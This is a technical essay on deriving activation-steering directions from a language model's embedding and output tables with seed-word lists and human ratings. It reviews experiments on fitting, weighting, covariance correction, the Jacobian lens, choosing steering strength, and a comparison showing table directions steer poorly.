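Ratings suit the problem better because they measure the concept itself. *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026), a study of emotion in images, describes how the NRC-VAD lexicon was built. Annotators saw four words at a time and chose the words that best and worst fitted one end of a scale. The lexicon's makers combined these choices into a score for each of 20,000 words.

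An engineer can use the scores as cut-offs, as *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* does. A word with a valence of 0.81 then counts as much as one with 0.99, and a word with 0.79 doesn't count at all. The alternative is to weight each word by how far its rating $r_i$ is from the average rating $\bar r$ of the words used:

$$v = \sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\, e_i$$

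This combines pleasant and unpleasant words in one sum with graded weights. The weights add up to zero, so the vector that all tokens share cancels out. It would not cancel if the engineer instead subtracted 0.5, the middle of the scale, and the list contained more pleasant words than unpleasant ones.

Ratings help only if the model's vectors encode the rated property. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) took words from a newer version of the lexicon, which has 44,728 English words, and projected a model's representations of them onto axes for valence and arousal. The best correlation with the human ratings was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. The paper's explanation is that a word's arousal depends on the situation, which the word alone doesn't supply. These axes came from the model's activations, so the figures for an embedding table could differ. Still, the results give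 more reason to trust valence ratings as weights than arousal ratings.

### Fitting a direction to ratings

It's possible to go further and choose the direction that reproduces the ratings best. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, tried this on properties such as the danger of animals and the cost of clothes. They looked for a direction $f$ on which the position of each word matches its rating $y_i$, up to a scale $c$ and an offset $b$:

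$$J_f = \sum_i (e_i \cdot f - c\,y_i - b)^2$$

They compared it with the usual seed-word direction, which for danger came from "dangerous", "deadly" and "threatening" against "safe", "harmless" and "calm". They also tried a combination that adds the seed words to the data with extreme ratings and adds a penalty when $f$ points away from the seed-word direction. The scores below are the share of word pairs that each direction puts in the right order; guessing would give about 0.5. BERT and RoBERTa are older language models, and their word vectors here are averages of hidden states over many sentences.

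| Vectors | Seed words only | Ratings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| BERT | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

Using ratings alone caused overfitting, so it did worse than ranking the words by how common they are, which scored 0.58. Most sets had about 50 rated words, and GloVe vectors have 300 dimensions, so many directions match the ratings exactly. When Erk and Apidianaki shuffled the ratings, they still got a perfect fit every time. The seed words help by ruling out most of the directions that match the ratings.

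The combination helped most where the seed words alone scored lowest, adding an average of 27.3 percentage points in the bottom fifth of cases and 1.7 in the top fifth. For formality and complexity, where the seed words already worked well, the combination scored slightly lower than the seed words with GloVe vectors. Fitting is therefore mainly worth trying when a seed-word direction ranks rated words poorly.

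Overfitting would be worse in a language model's table. With rows of 2,560 numbers, a direction can generally match any ratings of 2,560 words, even meaningless ones. One way to avoid this is to keep the centroids fixed and fit only the category weights, so that $\sum_k w_k\,(\hat c_k \cdot e_i)$ matches the rating of each word $i$. Three categories require fitting only three weights and an offset, so a hundred rated words outside the seed lists should be enough. However, adjusting the weights can't correct badly chosen centroids.

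### Negative weights for unwanted categories

A category can also have a negative weight. If the joy words bring in religious language, for example, the engineer can make a list of religious words and subtract its centroid. *AutoLexSteer* similarly subtracts related words from a target word, giving them a weight of −1. In its tests, the resulting table direction averaged only 0.43 out of 2 from a model judge, so subtraction alone doesn't make a table direction steer well.

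A weight of −1 is often too much. Suppose the unit centroids for joy and religion have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Then

$$\hat c_{\text{rel}} \cdot (\hat c_{\text{joy}} - \hat c_{\text{rel}}) = 0.6 - 1 = -0.4$$

and the direction pushes away from religion, when the aim was to leave it alone. The neutral weight is −0.6, the negative of the cosine similarity. With several wanted and unwanted categories, solving $Gw = t$ finds all the weights together, where $t$ has a 1 for each wanted category, a 0 for each one to leave alone and a negative number for anything to push away from. Removing the religious component has its own cost, since the new direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with the original joy centroid.

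*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tests negative weighting on directions built from texts. It takes the mean hidden state for the target concept, $\mu_t$, and subtracts the mean over all concepts, $\mu_G$. With ten concepts, the target gets a weight of 0.9 and each of the others gets −0.1. In all three models tested, this steered better than the ordinary difference in means, which uses a single neutral set of texts for comparison.

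The paper then filters the result. It measures how widely the hidden states of each concept spread around $\mu_G$ in every direction and records this in a matrix, $S_t$ for the target and $\bar S$ for the average of the other concepts. It computes

$$A_t = S_t - r\,\bar S, \qquad v_t = P_t(\mu_t - \mu_G)$$

where $r$ sets how heavily variation in the other concepts counts against a direction. The matrix $P_t$ keeps only the part of the vector that lies along the leading eigenvectors of $A_t$, which are directions where the target varies a lot and the others vary little. The paper calls the whole method contrastive covariance steering.

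To test the filter, the researchers planted a misleading topic in the training texts. They sorted the texts for ten concepts into five topics and built a balanced set and a skewed set, in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic. Without the filter, the steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 on the balanced set to 0.306 on the skewed one. With the filter, it fell by 12%, to 0.543. Removing the planted topic using topic labels gave 0.583. The cosine similarity with the planted topic's direction was 0.849 for the unfiltered vector and 0.071 for the filtered one, so the filter removed almost all of the topic without topic labels.

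The paper didn't test centroids from an embedding table. Subtracting the mean of all categories would be easy there because it needs only the centroids, and the experiments suggest that five to ten other concepts give most of the benefit. The filter is harder to apply because twenty seed words can show variation in at most 20 of 2,560 dimensions, and according to the paper, its estimates of spread become unreliable with few samples. An engineer might estimate the spread from the whole table instead, but that would no longer show how one category differs from another.

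### Weights that change with the prompt

All these weights are fixed before the model receives a prompt. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets them separately for each prompt, to stop models from complying with harmful requests. A request can involve both privacy violations and financial fraud, and steering against one may have no effect on the other.

For each of seven harm categories, their safety direction is the difference in means between safe and unsafe examples. When a prompt arrives, they compare its hidden state $z$, scaled to length 1, with the unsafe average $u_k$ and the safe average $s_k$ of each category, also scaled:

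$$m_k = z \cdot u_k - z \cdot s_k, \qquad w_k = \text{clip}\left(\frac{m_k - \alpha_k}{\beta_k},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

The function "clip" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The constants $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ come from further examples and make the scores comparable across categories, so that a typical safe prompt gets a weight of 0 and a clearly unsafe one gets 1. The method then rotates the hidden state towards the weighted sum of the safety directions, by an angle that also depends on the weights.

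In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of harmful prompts that got a safe response rose from 72.4% without steering to 92.7%, compared with 87.1% for ordinary difference-in-means steering. Wang and colleagues also replaced the calibrated weights with simpler ones and left the rest of the method unchanged:

| Weights | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated for each prompt | 93.8% | 92.7% | 97.5% |
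| Only the highest-scoring category | 93.1% | 90.6% | 97.3% |
| Equal for all categories | 91.9% | 90.1% | 96.2% |

Equal weights lowered performance by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. A fixed rotation angle lowered it by more than 4.5 points in both Qwen and Llama, so adjusting the strength to the prompt mattered more in those models than getting the mixture of categories right. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who weights categories equally, but Wang and colleagues didn't test embedding-table centroids either.

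Their weights would also be hard to compute from word lists alone, because calibrating them requires the hidden states of safe and unsafe prompts. They found that as few as ten examples per category were enough to estimate good safety directions. An engineer who has collected prompts for calibration could therefore use some of them to build the directions too, instead of the word lists.

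## Why would a direction from the table work inside the network?

A row of either table represents a single word, while steering changes a hidden state, which represents a stretch of text. Adding a row to a hidden state could easily be meaningless. The case for adding it is clearest at the last layer, where only the unembedding table follows.

### The last layer

Adding $\alpha v$ to the last hidden state changes the logit of token $t$ to

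$$z'_t = u_t \cdot (h_L + \alpha v) = z_t + \alpha\,(u_t \cdot v)$$

if we leave out the final rescaling for now. The rise is the same in every prompt. A rise of $\delta$ multiplies the token's odds by $e^\delta$ against any token whose logit hasn't changed. With a strength of 5 and some invented dot products:

| Token | $u_t \cdot v$ | Rise in logit | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| "joy" | 0.6 | 3 | 20 |
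| "cheerful" | 0.4 | 2 | 7.4 |
| "table" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If "joy" and "cheerful" each had a 1% probability before steering, and no other logit changed, their probabilities would rise to about 16% and 6%.

When $v$ is the centroid of the seed words' unembedding rows minus a baseline $b$, the dot product is

$$u_t \cdot v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{w \in P} u_t \cdot u_w - u_t \cdot b$$

Each token therefore gains according to its average dot product with the seeds. The seed words usually gain most, and similar unlisted words gain too. But a text can use "joy" more often without becoming more joyful, so this doesn't show that the direction steers towards the concept.

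The final rescaling complicates the arithmetic. In its most common form, the model divides the hidden state by its length, multiplies it by the square root of its width $d$, and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Those constants can be folded into the unembedding rows, which gives adjusted rows $\tilde u_t$ and the logit

$$z'_t = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\lVert h_L + \alpha v \rVert}\,\left(\tilde u_t \cdot h_L + \alpha\,\tilde u_t \cdot v\right)$$

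With a width of 2,560 and a hidden state of length 253, the factor in front is about 0.2, so a strength of 5 would raise the logit of "joy" by only about 0.6. A large $\alpha$ also lengthens the hidden state, which shrinks the part of the logits that came from the prompt.

Madsen, Ismail et al. (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model that uses this arithmetic. A layer of concept vectors comes directly before the output table, so each concept's contribution to a logit can be calculated exactly. Ordinary models have no such layer, and engineers usually steer them at much earlier layers.

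The argument also depends on the unembedding table. In an untied model, where the embedding and unembedding tables are separate, adding the embedding row of "joy" here would barely change the logit of "joy".

### The first layer and the ones after it

The embedding table has an exact case of its own at the other end of the network. Before the first layer, the hidden state at "sad" is just the row $e_{\text{sad}}$, and steering it with a strength of 1 gives

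$$e_{\text{sad}} + (e_{\text{happy}} - e_{\text{sad}}) = e_{\text{happy}}$$

Every layer then computes what it would if the text had contained "happy" at that position. (Some models first multiply the rows by a constant, and in those models the direction must be multiplied by the same constant.) Adding the difference at any other token gives a vector that matches no row in the embedding table. The layers may process "table" plus this difference as "table" with a slightly happier meaning, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee it.

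Between these two ends, the hidden state goes from identifying the current word to predicting the next one. If a tied model's layers did nothing, the hidden state at "They" would usually have a high dot product with the row for "They", and the model would tend to write "They They They". The layers have to override the current word and write the next one in coordinates that suit the output table. When the two tables are separate, nothing in training makes them use the same coordinates.

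Steering in the middle of the network does have one thing in its favour. Because the residual stream is a running sum, a vector added at layer $\ell$ is still in it at the end:

$$h'_L = h_L + \alpha v + R(\alpha)$$

The term $R(\alpha)$ is everything that the later layers do differently because of the steering. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) show in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that it stays bounded however large $\alpha$ gets, because each layer rescales its input before using it. When $\alpha$ is very large, the added vector therefore outweighs everything else. The logits approach the result of rescaling $v$ and multiplying it with the output table, and no longer depend on the prompt.

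So a direction made from unembedding rows will push the model towards its seed words from any layer if the strength is high enough. But at useful strengths, $R(\alpha)$ may reinforce the push, cancel it or turn it into something else.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues built directions from generated texts and tested them at large strengths on eleven models. At a strength of 200, the most likely tokens for the "joy" direction included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and those for "medical" included "clinical" and "patients". Directions learned from whole texts matched recognisable words in the output table. The match was clearer when steering at middle or late layers than at early ones.

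Other concepts had less obvious words. For the "apathetic" direction, the tokens included "okay", "yeah" and "whatnot", which an apathetic person might say. An engineer writing a seed list would probably start with "apathy" and "indifferent" instead. For "lying", the tokens included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth". A word list built from synonyms could miss much of what the text-based direction contains.

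### Reading the middle layers with the output table

If hidden states in the middle of the network used the same coordinates as those in the last layer, the unembedding table could convert them to token scores too. The logit lens, a technique from around 2020, tests this by multiplying an intermediate hidden state by the unembedding table as though it came from the last layer. The highest-scoring tokens are a guess at what the model represents at that point.

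The guess is reasonable in late layers and gets worse in earlier ones. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) attributes the success in late layers to the residual connections, which carry much of the hidden state forward unchanged. In earlier layers, the logit lens often produces uninterpretable words.

The later tuned lens corrects for this drift with a linear map for each layer. It learns each map by matching the lens's prediction to the model's final output, which can make the map skip over intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues found that when a model had to work out something it wouldn't write down, the tuned lens tended to show the eventual output instead. They consider it less useful than the logit lens for studying internal computation.

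Because of the drift, a word-list direction built from unembedding rows should work better late in the network than early. But a lens only reads hidden states, and a vector that is good for reading a concept may work poorly when added to them.

### Word directions and steering directions

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes the space of output words, which contains the unembedding rows, from the space of contexts, which contains the last hidden states. A concept such as male–female has a direction in each space, and the two directions can differ even at the last layer.

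- In the word space, it is the shared direction of differences such as $u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}$ and $u_{\text{woman}} - u_{\text{man}}$.
- In the context space, it is the difference between the hidden states of texts such as "She is the monarch of England" and "He is the monarch of England".

Steering takes place in the context space. A good steering direction $s$ for gender should raise the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing unrelated odds, such as those of "roi" (French for "king") against "king". The logit formula implies that $s$ must have a positive dot product with the gender direction in the word space and a dot product of 0 with the English–French direction.

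A word direction may itself fail this test. Suppose the word direction for gender is (1, 0) and the one for English–French is (0.6, 0.8). Steering with (1, 0) raises the scores of female words by 1 but also raises those of French words by 0.6. Steering with (1, −0.75) still raises the scores of female words by 1 but leaves those of French words unchanged, since $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$.

Finding this correction directly would require the word directions of thousands of concepts. Park, Choe and Veitch avoid this by assuming that, for a random word from the vocabulary, the scores along the steering directions of two unrelated concepts are uncorrelated. For example, knowing that the word is French barely helps us guess whether it refers to a man or a woman.

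This is enough to find the steering directions. Take as many unrelated concepts as the space has dimensions. Put their word directions in the columns of a matrix $G$ and their steering directions in the columns of $S$, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of all unembedding rows. Each steering direction should affect only its own concept, so with suitable lengths $S^\top G = I$. The assumption about the vocabulary makes $S^\top \Sigma S$ a diagonal matrix, which we can call $D$. Then

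$$G^{-1}\Sigma S = D \quad\Rightarrow\quad S = \Sigma^{-1} G D$$

Since $D$ only changes the lengths, the steering direction for a word direction $g$ points along $\Sigma^{-1} g$. Multiplying by the inverse covariance shrinks the parts of $g$ along which the whole vocabulary varies a lot, where a push would affect many other words.

The same matrix defines what the paper calls a causal inner product, a replacement for the ordinary dot product between word directions:

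$$\langle g_1, g_2 \rangle = g_1^\top \Sigma^{-1} g_2$$

The inner product $g_1^\top \Sigma^{-1} g_2$ is 0 for two concepts that can vary independently. It also measures how far the steering direction for the first concept moves the logits along the second.

In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, Park, Choe and Veitch tested 27 concepts, including verb tenses, capital letters and pairs of languages. For each concept, they averaged the differences between paired words, as in the paired word lists described earlier. They left out one pair at a time and checked whether its difference matched the average of the rest. For every concept except thing–part, it matched much better than the differences between random pairs did.

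They also steered the last hidden state after "Long live the", where the model's first choice was "king". With the corrected male–female direction, "Queen" came first at a strength of 0.1 and "queen" from 0.2. At 0.4, the top five also included "lady", "woman" and "women". The direction hardly changed the odds of "King" against "king", so it had little effect on capitalisation.

This is the strongest theoretical support for word-list steering, and it favors $\Sigma^{-1}v$ over the plain difference of averages $v$. The covariance matrix can be computed from the table alone. The two versions are still worth comparing, because the inverse also magnifies errors in $v$ along directions in which the vocabulary hardly varies, and a short seed list produces many errors. Separating concepts can also remove wanted associations. Kozlowski and colleagues found that whitening an embedding table, which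 has a similar effect on scores, reduced agreement with human ratings.

The theory also covers only the last layer. Park, Choe and Veitch leave open how to define a causal inner product for earlier layers.

### Topics without an opposite

A topic such as animals has no opposite, so pairs such as "king" and "queen" don't help find its direction. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to such concepts and estimates their directions from word lists.

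An animal direction should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between them. If it raised "dog" more than "cat", it would be partly a dog direction. At the last layer, this requires every animal word to have the same dot product with the direction, and every other word to have a dot product of 0. Real models can meet this condition only approximately.

A plain centroid generally doesn't, because words similar to many others on the list gain more than outliers. To correct for this, Park and colleagues first centre and whiten the unembedding rows:

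$$g_t = \Sigma^{-1/2}(u_t - \bar u)$$

Here $\bar u$ is the average unembedding row. They then compute the centroid $m$ of the listed words and the covariance matrix $C$ of those words, and take the direction

$$\hat d = \frac{C^{+} m}{\lVert C^{+} m \rVert}$$

where $C^{+}$ is a generalised inverse. Finally, they multiply $\hat d$ by its dot product with $m$, so that its length reflects how strongly the listed words share it. This is a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating groups. To steer the original hidden state, one has to multiply the result by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ once more.

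An invented example shows the effect of $C^{+}$. The first coordinate measures how much a word is about animals and the second how much it is about farming, with "cow" at (1, 2), "wolf" at (1, 0) and the centroid of the whole list at (1, 1). Steering along the centroid would raise "cow" three times as much as "wolf". If the listed words have a variance of 0.1 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, the corrected direction is proportional to (10, 1) and raises "cow" only 1.2 times as much as "wolf".

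The lists came from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into a hierarchy, so that "dog" falls under "mammal" and "mammal" under "animal". Park and colleagues added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept every category with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, which left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. Because 50 words are few compared with the number of dimensions in each embedding, they used a shrinkage estimator for $C$, which pulls an unreliable covariance estimate towards a simpler one.

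Park and colleagues tested whether a direction also fitted words that weren't used to build it, which is their most useful test for someone with a seed list. They built each noun direction from 70% of the category's words and scored the remaining 30% on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. The held-out members scored near 1 and random words near 0. When they shuffled the rows among the tokens, the held-out members scored near 0 as well, so the original result depended on what the words mean. Results for Llama-3-8B were similar.

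They also computed how much a direction would move the logits of word pairs. Here each direction has length 1 in the whitened coordinates, and the numbers are means and standard deviations over many pairs:

| Direction added | Shift between the two sides | Shift within a subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile: −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food: 0.38 ± 1.54 |
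| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player: −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The intended shifts are large, with the animal direction multiplying the odds of an animal word relative to a plant word by about 170. The unintended shifts nearly average out, but they still change the odds within individual pairs of words. A shift of 1.22, one standard deviation in the first row, changes the odds between one mammal word and one reptile word by a factor of 3.4.

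The paper's best-known claim is about the geometry of these directions, for example that the animal direction is perpendicular to the difference between the mammal and animal directions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that whitening makes almost everything nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions. It found the same geometry with categories of random objects, such as "toaster" and "penguin", and with an untrained output table. Joy and sadness were also nearly perpendicular, though one would expect them to be opposites.

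Park and colleagues did control for the predicted right angles. When they chose the training words separately for each category, the right angles remained in the real table and disappeared in the shuffled one. The objection is still a good reason not to judge a seed list by whether its direction is perpendicular to others, but it doesn't undermine the test on held-out words, because near-perpendicularity can't explain why unseen animal words score near 1.

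If the whitened directions for joy and sadness are perpendicular, steering away from joy won't produce sadness, so anyone who wants to be able to steer toward either emotion needs a separate list for each.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) offers an explanation for the hierarchy that doesn't require exact right angles. It derives a related structure from how often words appear near one another, finds it in word2vec, and shows that it extends to language models. This may partly explain why arithmetic designed for static embeddings carries over. However, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that the WordNet method covers only the output table and single-token concepts, which excludes multi-token names such as "Babe Ruth".

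### Carrying output directions back to earlier layers

The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues provides the missing link between the output table and the middle layers. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Here the input is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the output is the last hidden state at the same or a later position $t'$. The lens averages this matrix over positions and over a thousand varied prompts:

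$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The average $J_\ell$ describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ usually affects the end of the network. Averaging over many prompts removes effects specific to one text. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which would mean later layers leave the change unaltered.

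Each token now gets its own vector at each layer:

$$j_t = J_\ell^\top u_t$$

If we ignore the final rescaling, adding a small $\alpha v$ at layer $\ell$ raises the logit of token $t$ by about

$$\alpha\, u_t \cdot (J_\ell v) = \alpha\,(j_t \cdot v)$$

on average. This is the last-layer formula with $j_t$ in place of $u_t$. It shows what can go wrong with a raw row: the dot product $j_{\text{joy}} \cdot u_{\text{joy}}$ may be small or even negative at an early layer. Using $j_{\text{joy}}$ as the direction avoids this, because its dot product with itself is always positive.

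This method suits word lists because the centroid of the vectors $j_w$ equals $J_\ell^\top$ times the centroid of the unembedding rows. An engineer can therefore compute the matrix once per layer and use it to convert any number of lists. The computation requires running a thousand prompts forwards and backwards through the model, but nobody has to label them.

To see whether the vectors affect behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They measured how much of the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" the hidden state contained, swapped the two amounts and left the rest alone. With $V$ for the matrix whose columns are the two vectors and $V^{+}$ for its generalised inverse, the steps are

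$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. In the example, the model then named rugby. Over 14 categories, the new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials, although it had started outside the top ten.

They repeated the swap with concept vectors made from hidden states. To make each vector, they asked the model to talk about the concept, took the hidden state just before its reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a combination of 16 token vectors and a remainder, and scaled all of them to the same size before swapping.

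| Vector used for the swap | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| Token vectors from the Jacobian lens | 88% |
| Token-based part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

The token-based part accounted for only about 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance, yet it produced nearly all of the vector's effect. This is encouraging for directions built from words. But the task was to name a word, which token vectors are designed to influence, and the rest of the concept vector could matter more for tone or style.

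A second experiment gives some evidence that the vectors do more than make the model say a word. Gurnee and colleagues added the vector for "lightning" while the model read a prompt that asked it to report any thought implanted in its activations. The model didn't write "lightning" until it reached the part of its answer where it reported the thought. Over 100 concepts, the model reported the added concept in most trials.

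The method's limits also apply to word lists. Readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the network, and the last few layers mostly represent the next token, so the middle layers are the natural place to use the converted directions. Each vector also corresponds to a single token, as in the table. The logit lens showed much of the same structure, but somewhat less reliably, so raw unembedding rows are a reasonable shortcut in later layers.

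### Choosing the strength from the logits

The formulas also suggest a way to set the steering strength. Instead of guessing $\alpha$, an engineer can decide how much the logits of the seed words should rise and work backwards. At the last layer, without the rescaling, a desired average rise of $\delta$ requires

$$\alpha = \frac{\delta}{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{w \in P} u_w \cdot v}$$

Multiplying the odds by 10 means raising the log-odds by $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. If the average dot product is 0.5, the strength should be $2.3 / 0.5 = 4.6$.

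In the middle of the network, it's safer to measure the effect than to calculate it, because the Jacobian formula covers a change at one position, while steering usually changes many positions and the effects add up. The engineer can run a few dozen ordinary prompts with and without steering at a small strength and record how much the seed words' logits rise relative to those of some neutral words. Dividing $\delta$ by the rise per unit of strength gives a first value for $\alpha$. It's worth measuring again at that value because the relationship between strength and rise isn't linear at higher strengths.

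The right rise depends on how common the seed words are. If a seed has a probability of 0.01% at each position, a 500-token text will contain it 0.05 times on average. A rise of 3 brings that to about once per text, which may be enough for a topic. The same rise would take a word's probability from 5% to about 50% and quickly make the text repetitive.

Higher strengths don't make every seed word more likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues treat a concept as a set of words, which suits word lists, though they warn that abstract concepts rarely correspond to such sets. In their simplified model, as strength increases, the probability of most target words rises to a peak, then falls as a few words with the largest logit shifts take up more of the probability. Words outside the concept peak earlier, so over some range of strengths the target words become more likely while the others become less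 likely. They saw the same rise and fall in real models.

The cost of steering grows faster than the strength at first. For small $\alpha$, their model predicts a rise in cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) of about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\,\text{Var}(u_t \cdot v)$$

where the variance is over the tokens that the unsteered model might have chosen next, averaged over contexts. Doubling a small strength therefore roughly quadruples the damage. The formula also explains why two directions with the same effect on the seed words can differ in cost: one that moves common, irrelevant words up and down has a larger variance.

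Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the largest strength at which the model still responds to the prompt and doesn't collapse onto a few tokens. The second step is to search up to that limit for the strength that produces most of the concept while keeping the rise in cross-entropy below a chosen threshold. A strength calculated from the logit shift is a good starting point for this search.

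Listing the tokens with the highest $\tilde u_t \cdot v$ before steering also helps, because these tokens dominate the output at very high strengths. In some of the experiments, punctuation such as "-" or "." became the most likely token and the text degenerated. Punctuation or word fragments at the top of the list are a sign that the direction needs a better baseline or better seeds.

The logit shift works less well for comparing a word-list direction with one built from texts. The text-based direction may produce a joyful paragraph while hardly raising the logit of "joy", so matching the two directions' logit shifts on the seed words would make the text-based one much too strong. It's better to tune each direction separately under the same limit on cross-entropy. Even a well-tuned strength is a compromise between prompts, because a given word peaks at a different strength in each context.

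## How well do these directions steer in experiments?

Few researchers have added a vector from a model's embedding table to its hidden states and measured what the model then wrote. Table directions did badly in the two direct tests. The more detailed test is a baseline in *AutoLexSteer*, a paper that promotes a different method, and the other is a brief check on an older model.

### Fifteen words in Llama

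*AutoLexSteer* steers a model from one word, the source, to a related word, the target. For example, a model that is about to write "treasury" should write "bank" instead. The 15 targets are common English nouns, from concrete ones such as "clinic" to abstract ones such as "luck".

The table-based direction is the target's embedding row minus the average row of the source words, $e_t - \bar e_S$, scaled to length 1. The main test has only one source word, so the direction for "bank" uses only the rows for "bank" and "treasury".

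The vector it competes with also comes from words, but the model has to read them. They are clues for a guessing game like Hangman. The clues for "bank" and "treasury" both include "money" and "finance", but one list adds "teller" and "account" and the other adds "bonds" and "reserve". Neither list names its answer. The steps are:

1. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, writes 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words.
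2. Filters remove lists that give the answer away, lists that GPT-4o judges unsuitable on a second look, and near-duplicates.
3. A further filter trains a simple classifier on the steered model's hidden states and drops pairs that the classifier can't separate well.
4. The steered model reads the remaining pairs, about 130 of them, and the direction is the difference in means at the last token.

The researchers tested both vectors on Llama-3.1-8B by having it complete three types of sentences, with 50 of each type for every target. The first type suggests the target (someone wants to deposit a paycheck), the second suggests the source (the government is moving public reserves), and the third suggests neither (someone has booked a vaccine appointment).

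GPT-4o then compared each steered continuation with the unsteered one and scored it 0 for no improvement, 1 for a partial shift towards the target and 2 for a clear one. The rise in perplexity measured the damage to the text. The averages over the 15 targets were:

| Sentence suggests | Score, table | Score, clues | Perplexity rise, table | Perplexity rise, clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target | 0.43 | 1.28 | 2.17 | 0.19 |
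| The source | 0.21 | 0.66 | 1.71 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.24 | 0.18 | 1.42 | 0.08 |

The table direction got about a third of the clue-based vector's score and did about eleven times as much damage. It also wasn't selective. The shift was wanted in sentences that suggested the source, but for all 15 words the direction scored slightly higher on unrelated sentences.

The first row is hard to interpret because the researchers kept a sentence only if the model completed it with the intended word in at least three of five samples. The unsteered model would therefore often have written "bank" in those sentences anyway. The second row is a better test of changing one word into another, and the ratio between the two methods is about the same there.

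GPT-4o's scores seem reliable enough to trust a gap of this size. When the scores were converted to success or failure, they matched the majority verdict of three human annotators on 87% of 200 continuations. But the paper doesn't report a score for a random vector of the same length, so it's hard to tell whether 0.21 means weak steering or none.

### The right word in the wrong sense

For the sentence about public reserves, the unsteered model wrote "treasury". Steering with the clue-based vector changed this to "bank", and steering with the table direction changed it to "bank of the river, away from the rising flood".

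This is one of five examples in the paper. In four of them, the table direction made the model write the target word, but the word didn't fit the context. In one, an ambulance took a man to the hospital, "where the clinic staff attended to him". In another, a woman felt guilt but "the shame still lingered". In the fifth, the target word "airport" never appeared because the travellers stayed at a train station. GPT-4o was instructed not to reward a continuation merely for mentioning the target once, so the direction could still have brought in the word fairly often despite the low scores.

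One explanation for the river is that the embedding table has a single row for "bank", which covers both its river and money meanings. Subtracting "treasury" may strengthen the river meaning relative to the financial one, since it removes some of the financial meaning the two words share and leaves the river meaning intact. The paper doesn't test this explanation. The clue lists avoid the problem because "teller" and "account" make the financial meaning clear before anyone records a hidden state.

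*AutoLexSteer* also tried five source words per target, so that "bank" was contrasted with "treasury", "lender", "brokerage", "exchange" and "fund". This hardly helped the table direction:

| | Table | Clues |
|---|---|---|
| Score, one source | 0.43 | 1.28 |
| Score, five sources | 0.47 | 1.46 |
| Perplexity rise, five sources | 2.35 | 0.29 |
| Score on sentences suggesting a related word left out of the five | 0.16 | 0.59 |

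The first three rows are for sentences that suggest the target. However, the extra words are all on the source side, and the target is still one row. In the *SemAxis* experiments on static embeddings, an axis built from ten words at each pole ranked positive and negative words far better than one built from a typical single pair. So the Llama test gives little evidence about a direction with a full list of seed words at both ends.

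### Could better tuning have rescued it?

The researchers tested the table direction at settings chosen for the clue-based vector. They scaled it to that vector's length and added it at the same layer (11) with the same strength (1.7). Equal lengths are the right choice for comparing directions alone, and *Steering Awareness* (2025), a study of whether models notice that someone is steering them, also uses them to compare ways of extracting vectors. But equal lengths may not show how well each direction can steer at its best strength. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to make a Llama model obsessed with the tower, found that the best strength was about half the size of a layer's typical activation and that the range of acceptable strengths was narrow. The strength used for the table direction could easily have fallen outside that direction's own acceptable range.

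The researchers tried tuning the layer and strength separately for the table direction. Steering was poor at every setting and none was clearly best, so they returned to the shared setting. They give no scores for these attempts, but poor tuning alone seems unlikely to explain the weak steering.

Careful curation of the clues also explains only part of the gap. Without the filter that checks whether the model can tell the two lists apart, the clue-based score fell from 1.28 to 0.84, still about twice the table's score.

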